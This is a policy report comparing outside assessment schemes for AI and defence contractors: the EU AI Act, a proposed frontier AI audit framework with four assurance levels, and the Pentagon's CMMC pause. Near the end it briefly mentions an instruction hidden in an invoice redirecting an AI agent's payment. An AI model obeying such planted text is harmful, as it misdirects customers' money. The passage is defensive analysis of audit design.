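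Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission says it reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then treats manufacturers that rely on the standard as compliant with the legal requirements it covers.

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The cybersecurity standard is further behind. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published a draft in May and took comments until 15 July. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard's scope closely follows the wording of Article 15, and the standard is meant to provide objective criteria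 for judging technical measures. Those criteria will be its most important part, because without them it would only repeat the law.

Following EN 18286 doesn't help a biometrics provider avoid a notified body, because the option to do without one depends on standards for the system itself, including its cybersecurity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't help either, since 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

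Vendors can also meet the cybersecurity duty through the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that fulfils that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

#### What a notified body looks at

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where they need it. They can require more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out their own. They can visit the provider's premises, and they carry out periodic audits, during which they may test the system again.

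Access to the trained model is much more restricted. A notified body can have it only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. An assessor that accepts the provider's tests could therefore issue a certificate without sending the system any hostile inputs itself. The reliability of the assessment then depends largely on whether the assessor can recognise a weak test.

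In most cases the provider chooses its notified body. It must declare in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another body, which prevents it from collecting several opinions at once and using the most favorable. It can still start with a body known to be lenient, as the plants in Gujarat could.

The July amendment changes this for some companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it. The Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for any third-party assessment of those systems. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can replace it for doing the job badly, but the provider still pays the body directly. The change will probably cover few systems, mainly biometric ones, because most others use internal control or fall under product laws.

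According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates last up to four years in the eight areas and up to five for regulated products, and a notified body can renew them after a reassessment. Four years is a long time in AI, so a certificate's value will depend largely on the provider's duty to report changes that could affect compliance and on the rule that a substantial modification requires a new assessment. An internal control assessment has no fixed expiry, but it must also be repeated after a substantial modification.

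### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

A developer of a leading AI model can affect many more people than the vendor of any single product built on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify such developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

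The proposal covers developers that keep their model weights private. It leaves out companies that only build on other people's models, such as the invoice vendor, although its reasoning applies to them indirectly. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test the public version of a model thoroughly and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A company might also protect its public service well while leaving the stored weights exposed.

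#### The four assurance levels

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

An AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and concentrates on one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and sees a limited amount of internal information. This should reveal dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its documents, but it would miss undisclosed systems and practices that differ from what the documents describe. The proposal's example of a conclusion at this level is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, a result that depends on the amount of testing as well as on the system. Brundage and colleagues concede that this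 wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields, but recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. The auditor reads internal safety documents and records of decisions, sees parts of the training data and testing logs, and interviews staff in several departments. It repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers receive. That check would have caught some of the mix-ups over settings and fallback models in published security tests. The auditor could detect sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it would still assume that the parts it didn't sample resemble those it did, and that the company isn't trying to deceive it. The proposal sets this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

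At AAL-3, the auditor works with the company for years, has full access to the inside of every model and can examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring checks for changes, and records of computing power help expose undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor. Such an audit should catch most concealment, but could fail if somebody tampered with the monitoring equipment.

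AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-funded company determined to cheat. It would need tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers. It is modelled on arms control, and one suggested use is verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

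#### Secrecy and cost

Developers can object that so much access would put their trade secrets at risk, and some of the material would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. According to the proposal, secrecy makes independent audits more necessary, because the public can't judge evidence it isn't allowed to see. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with different people seeing different parts of the material. The company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

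Other industries use most of these methods. Companies negotiating a merger, for example, show their secrets to a separate team that takes no part in running the business. The newer technical methods are less proven. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side hide its material from the other during a test, but only on small systems that weren't in production. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. This seems to be the strongest part of the answer, since a company could otherwise use secrecy to keep the worst evidence out of the audit.

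Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The lowest figure is 50 times the $6,000 that DeepDelver says Delve offered for a package including a SOC 2 report. Frontier developers can afford these costs, but few start-ups could. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose matching the level to the danger and automating some of the work, though they acknowledge that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power. They also acknowledge that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear costs that their competitors avoid.

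Some of the proposal's many authors work for AIUC and other organisations that test or certify AI systems, and could gain if more companies had to buy audits. But the proposal also includes measures that would constrain auditors, such as a body that inspects them and can withdraw their accreditation.

### The conditions behind the demand

| Scheme | Who judges | Evidence seen | Is the product tested? | How long the result lasts |
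|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The vendor | Whatever the vendor's staff consult | Only if the vendor chooses | Describes the service when the vendor answered |
| Valid-AI-ted badge | A language model | The vendor's written answers | No | Applies to the answers submitted |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An outside certifier or auditor | The management system or SOC 2 evidence; on current routes, AI controls too | Attacks aren't a listed step | Depends on the underlying certificate or report |
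| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certifier | Policies, records and interviews | Attacks aren't required | Normally three years, with yearly visits |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC tests; a separate auditor assesses | Policies and controls; by one auditor's account, also code, settings and logs | Yes, with attacks at least every three months | 12 months |
| AI Act, internal control | The provider | Its own documents and processes | By the provider | Until a substantial modification |
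| AI Act, notified body | An approved outside body | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | By the notified body if the provider's tests fall short | Up to four or five years |
| Frontier audit, AAL-1 and AAL-2 (proposed) | An independent auditor | Model access and some internal information; at AAL-2, also decision records and wider interviews | Yes, with attacks | Until an assumption behind the conclusion fails |

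The AI Act and the frontier proposal both start from the most obvious reason for requiring an outside assessment, the possibility of serious harm. Under the Act, though, that possibility alone isn't enough to require one. A system that rejects job applicants unfairly can do a lot of damage, yet its provider may assess it alone. For biometric systems, the requirement depends on whether the provider has fully applied an agreed standard. This makes sense because a company has the most room to decide in its own favour when it judges itself against a vague requirement. The same reasoning would favour outside assessment of products that vendors map to an OWASP list.

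The case for an outside assessment is stronger when customers can't see the evidence. They can check some claims about open-source software such as Microsoft's toolkit themselves, but they can't begin to check claims about a closed model without help. The restriction on notified bodies' access to models is therefore a real weakness, because an outside assessment loses much of its value if the assessor sees only what the provider has written.

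Outside assessment also becomes more worthwhile when many people rely on the same product. A hundred customers could share one competent assessor's findings instead of each sending the vendor a questionnaire and lacking the skill to judge the answers. The Alliance's registry and the frontier proposal both depend on this saving of effort. However, if the assessor makes a mistake, it misleads all the customers who share the findings.

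The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas, but it has to consider whether there are enough capable bodies, as well as how well internal control is working. A shortage of assessors could count against an extension, so the absence of a legal requirement is weak evidence that self-assessment is safe. The invoice agent moves money, its code is closed, and its customers can't easily test it, yet none of these rules would require its vendor to admit an outside assessor. A customer that wants an independent assessment would have to write it into the contract.

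## The Pentagon's dispute over compulsory audits

A customer that requires outside assessment in its contracts needs enough assessors, and suppliers willing to pay them. The US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, planned to require outside assessment of contractors that hold sensitive information. In July 2026, four months before the requirement was due to take effect for many of them, the department suspended the plan and went back to relying mainly on self-assessment.

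### Three levels and four phases

The plan is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). According to GAO, the department started it after the Inspector General's 2019 audit of contractors and simplified it in 2024. The first two levels check whether contractors have the safeguards the government already requires, without adding new ones.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
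|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a government contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | 110 | The contractor, every three years; if the CUI is defence-related, an accredited private firm instead |
| 3 | CUI that needs extra protection | The same 110, plus 24 | Government inspectors, every three years |

Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Each military programme's managers choose the level for a contract based on how sensitive its information is.

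Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025, with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 would have brought in private assessors at Level 2 a year later. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives November 2027 as the start date for Level 3 inspections and November 2028 as the date for including all covered contracts. The slow start was meant to give the assessment industry time to grow. In March 2026 GAO warned that the department hadn't worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO thought frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

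### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the department announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) that it was suspending Phase 2 and every later milestone. It kept the Phase 1 self-assessments, the 110 requirements and the contract clause that obliges companies to protect sensitive information, and promised "select government-led assessments" during the suspension.

*DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that programme managers have been ordered not to require new outside assessments. They have also been told to remove existing requirements for them from solicitations and, at the next opportunity, from contracts. The orders also cover Level 3. A shortage of private assessors can't explain this, because government staff carry out Level 3 assessments.

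The department argues that it needs more suppliers and that CMMC drives them away. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, quote a memo in which the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, calls the programme "structurally incompatible" with expanding the supplier base quickly. According to the US Small Business Administration (SBA), as reported by Troutman (2026), certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. ACRA's *Share Your Comments About CMMC Compliance* cites the department's figures of more than 100,000 companies needing assessment and only about 100 accredited assessors.

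This argument is serious, because a small company with a useful product can often sell it to commercial customers instead, and a security certificate doesn't help the department if nobody will supply the part. But the department didn't say in its announcement how many companies had left. Phase 2 hadn't started, so any that left were either anticipating it or struggling with requirements that the suspension didn't remove.

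Davies also objects that CMMC relies too much on checks at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but it applies equally to a self-assessment that a contractor repeats every three years.

The department has no assessments or software to sell, but it has interests on both sides of the question. Its leaders have orders to buy faster and from more companies, and it bears the loss if someone steals weapons data from a supplier.

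### The review and the lawsuit

The department gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms and asked the public for information. The SBA Office of Advocacy lists the seven questions, which include what the biggest costs are and which controls reduce risk most. Companies had until 14 August to answer. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the task force includes officials from several parts of the department, the White House and the SBA, the agency behind the $593,800 estimate.

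By 9 September the department had received more than 1,100 responses. Davies told DefenseScoop that over half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. But the respondents weren't a random sample of contractors, and a company facing an assessment in November had reason to write in. Davies also said that assessors had asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and admitted, "This is still something that we need to resolve for".

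In October, Federal News Network reported on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. According to *CMMC Pause*, an account of the reporting by the security company Hive Systems, respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments.

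The same account lists the task force's options. Some are modest, such as more consistent guidance for assessors and better labelling of sensitive information. Others, such as credit for assessments under other frameworks, new deadlines for fixing gaps and a move to a newer edition of the 110 requirements, would take longer. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. At the end of October, the department had approved none of these options.

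The pause was still in place in December, when an assessment firm in Florida sued the Pentagon. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports the firm's claim that the department bypassed public rulemaking. The firm earns its income from these assessments, but that doesn't affect the legal question. CMMC is set out in federal regulations, and the department suspended a large part of it by memo.

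### What the assessors want

The Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessment firms, says in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It argues that the department's only alternatives to certification by private firms are self-assessment and government inspection. In its view, self-assessment has failed even with the threat of False Claims Act suits, and the government can't build a large enough inspectorate.

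The Cyber AB's best evidence is its own experience. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it reports that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that a practice assessment and the government's inspectors later supplied. It attributes this to a conflict of interest within organisations. The staff who report security faults to managers are usually responsible for security themselves, so any fault they report can look like their own failure. A small manufacturer probably has this problem too, since an organisation whose whole business is assessment had it.

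Another of its arguments is weaker. The Cyber AB argues that small firms can afford to comply, since about 80% of the accredited assessment firms are themselves small businesses that passed. But these firms sell security expertise, and a machine shop with no IT staff would find the same requirements much harder to meet.

The Cyber AB is the only body that accredits CMMC assessors, and its income from them depends on the programme surviving. Still, it proposes two changes that would reduce the fees its members charge. It would cut the minimum assessment team from three people to two, and let assessors examine only what has changed when a certified company alters its network. At present, a significant change requires a full reassessment, which discourages companies from improving their systems. The Cyber AB concedes that neither change would cut costs drastically, because most of the expense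 comes from implementing the requirements. It suggests helping with that expense through grants, tax credits or a secure computer system that small contractors could share.

Schellman, which assesses companies against CMMC and more than 90 other frameworks, also wants to keep the programme but trim it. Its *RFI Response* (2026) proposes that a company already validated under FedRAMP, ISO 27001 or SOC 2 should have to prove only what those frameworks don't cover. It would also replace the single pass mark with tiers based on how sensitive the information is. Schellman sells those other assessments too, so it would gain if they counted towards CMMC. The proposal is still sensible, provided that somebody compares the actual evidence, because a SOC 2 report may cover different systems from the ones that hold weapons data.

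Universities do research for the department and have no assessments to sell, but they do have an interest in cheaper compliance. They have asked for more flexible requirements and more help from the department's experts (Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argues against loosening the standard now (Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*).

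### PreVeil's middle course

PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to more than 3,000 small and medium contractors, proposes a stricter kind of self-assessment for them. Larger companies would still need outside certification. The plan has four parts:

- For a year, each small contractor puts in the most important controls first and uploads its security plan and technical evidence. A named senior executive signs a statement of specific facts, such as that every account with access to CUI uses multifactor authentication on a given date.
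- A language model or similar AI tool, built or accredited by the department, reads every submission. It either accepts the submission provisionally or sends the company for a full outside assessment at the company's own expense.
- Government inspectors and private assessors check a sample, including submissions that the AI tool accepted.
- From November 2027, a company with neither a certificate nor an accepted submission can't bid on contracts that require CMMC.

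The signed statement is the most attractive part. The contractor that the 2019 audit found was recording user activity on only 18 of its devices might honestly have ticked a box saying that it recorded activity, but it could hardly have signed a statement that it did so on every device without someone noticing that this was false.

The automated review is less certain, because a genuine screenshot from one of those 18 devices would look the same as one from a company with full coverage. PreVeil acknowledges that companies could stage evidence, that the tool would produce both false positives and false negatives, and that a central store of every contractor's weaknesses would be an extremely attractive target for spies. PreVeil is developing such a tool but hasn't validated it, and hopes to pilot it in 2027.

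PreVeil has a lot to gain from the plan, which would create demand for its AI tool and asks the department to accept end-to-end encryption, its main product, as a way to comply. It also insists on keeping the 110 requirements, which give many of its customers more reason to buy. But like the Cyber AB, PreVeil says that unverified self-assessment doesn't work. So neither the assessors' accreditor nor the leading advocate of self-assessment defends the department's present arrangement.

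### What the assessments would cost

The published figures differ partly because they measure different things. CSIS separates the cost of the assessment, the cost of preparing evidence for it and the cost of fixing problems. The SBA's $593,800 is about five times the highest estimate for an assessment in GAO's report, $117,768, and about 12 times the top of PreVeil's range of $30,000 to $50,000, so it is very unlikely to be the price of an assessment alone. If it includes the cost of safeguards, suspending assessments doesn't save that part, because contractors still have to put the safeguards in place.

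PreVeil says its plan would cost a small company $10,000 to $15,000 a year instead of $80,000 to $130,000, but this comparison greatly overstates the saving from dropping the outside assessment. The higher range includes $40,000 to $70,000 for consultants to prepare documents, which PreVeil says its software already does for $3,500 a year. It also includes the full price of an assessment, although a certificate normally lasts three years. Spread over that period, the assessment costs $10,000 to $17,000 a year. A company using PreVeil's products would pay about $12,000 a year for systems and documents, so adding an outside assessment would bring its total to roughly $22,000 to $28,000. Dropping the assessment would save around half of that, which is still worthwhile.

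Assessing all of the roughly 80,000 companies that PreVeil counts would cost $2.4 billion to $4 billion per three-year cycle, or about $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion a year.

The shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay than the cost. The figure of 100 assessors refers to firms, and the Cyber AB counts more than 1,100 certified individuals, enough for about 370 teams of three. To assess 80,000 companies every three years, each team would have to complete about 73 assessments a year, or more than one a week. Teams of two would each have to complete about 48. If one person did each assessment, as PreVeil proposes as a fallback, each assessor would have to complete about 24.

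Only about 2,000 contractors obtained certificates between early 2025 and August 2026, around a twentieth of the rate needed for full coverage. The slow pace partly reflects low demand, because few companies needed a certificate yet. The Cyber AB expected capacity to be sufficient by the end of 2028. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who thought the department needed thousands of assessors.

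### How many companies to inspect

PreVeil calls for "statistically significant sampling" but doesn't give a percentage. The right number depends on what the inspections are for.

If the department only wants to know how reliable self-assessments are, it could audit a random sample of about 385 companies. That would estimate the share with false scores to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence. The sample is about half a percent of the 80,000 companies, and at PreVeil's prices the audits would cost $12 million to $19 million. The department can't get this estimate from past government inspections, because the inspectors didn't choose companies at random.

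Deterring false scores takes more inspections, because each company has to believe that it might be next.

| Companies inspected each year | Inspections | Yearly cost at $30,000–50,000 each | Chance of inspection within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | $24–40 million | 3% |
| 5% | 4,000 | $120–200 million | 14% |
| 20% | 16,000 | $480–800 million | 49% |
| All, once every three years | about 26,700 | $0.8–1.3 billion | 100% |

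Suppose a company could save $35,000 over three years by skipping the safeguards and claiming to have them. It would lose money on average if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeded the saving. If the only penalty is a $50,000 outside assessment, the chance would have to be at least 70%, so PreVeil's threat of an assessment at the company's own expense is too weak by itself. With a penalty of $875,000, the amount Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay, a 4% chance is enough. The department could reach 4% over the three years by inspecting about 1.4% of companies a year.

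The result changes if compliance costs as much as the SBA estimate suggests. Deterring a company that could save $593,800 by not complying would take a 68% chance of an $875,000 penalty. That would mean inspecting nearly a third of companies every year, almost as many as under compulsory assessment. The department's own cost figure therefore supports more inspection of self-assessments.

These calculations assume that inspectors always find the fault, that a penalty always follows and that companies weigh the odds rationally. The first two assumptions are too optimistic, since the False Claims Act doesn't punish honest mistakes. But a company that depends on defence work may fear losing its contracts more than any fine. Even heavy sampling would miss many honest mistakes, which an attacker can exploit as easily as deliberate lies.

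PreVeil doesn't say who would pay the assessors for spot checks. Its list of the government's costs consists of forms, guides, a portal and an accreditation process. If the contractor chose and paid the assessors, the spot checks would have the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed.

### What carries over to AI vendors

An AI vendor that says it can't afford an audit may be wrongly including the cost of security work it needed to do anyway, as the SBA's estimate seems to. If the invoice vendor quotes $100,000, its customer should ask how much of that would go on finding every route to a tool and fixing the scheduler. Only the rest is the cost of proving that the work was done.

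Customers can also ask for this kind of specific signed statement without waiting for a government scheme. For example, an executive at the invoice vendor could sign a statement that in version 3.3, with the shipped settings, the agent has no way to run a tool missing from the approved list. The contract would need to specify a consequence for a false statement, because a private customer usually can't rely on the False Claims Act.

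Anyone planning compulsory AI audits should expect the same shortage of assessors, and probably a worse one, because testing an agent takes rarer skills than checking account settings. Starting with the riskiest products and keeping to the timetable would help. More than 110 firms had built businesses around CMMC when the department suspended Phase 2, and AI auditors will be slower to invest if they think a memo could end demand for their work.

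Sampling is harder to apply to AI vendors. The Pentagon is a single buyer that can identify its suppliers, hold them all to the same 110 requirements and refuse them contracts. No customer has that power over AI vendors in general, though a large online marketplace might have it over the vendors it lists. Sampling also makes sense only when there are many companies and a failure at one does limited harm. There are few frontier AI developers, and a serious failure at any of them could affect millions of people, so a regulator that wanted to inspect them would have little reason to inspect only some.

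Uploaded evidence would also miss more in an AI product than on a contractor's network. A screenshot could show that `enforce_list` was on, but a reviewer would need the code to discover that overnight jobs ignore it. The reviewer would also have to attack the agent to learn whether an instruction hidden in an invoice could redirect a payment. Even for ordinary networks, CMMC requires penetration tests only at Level 3. The Cyber AB wants the programme to use them more, but warns that contractors often skip them because of the cost.
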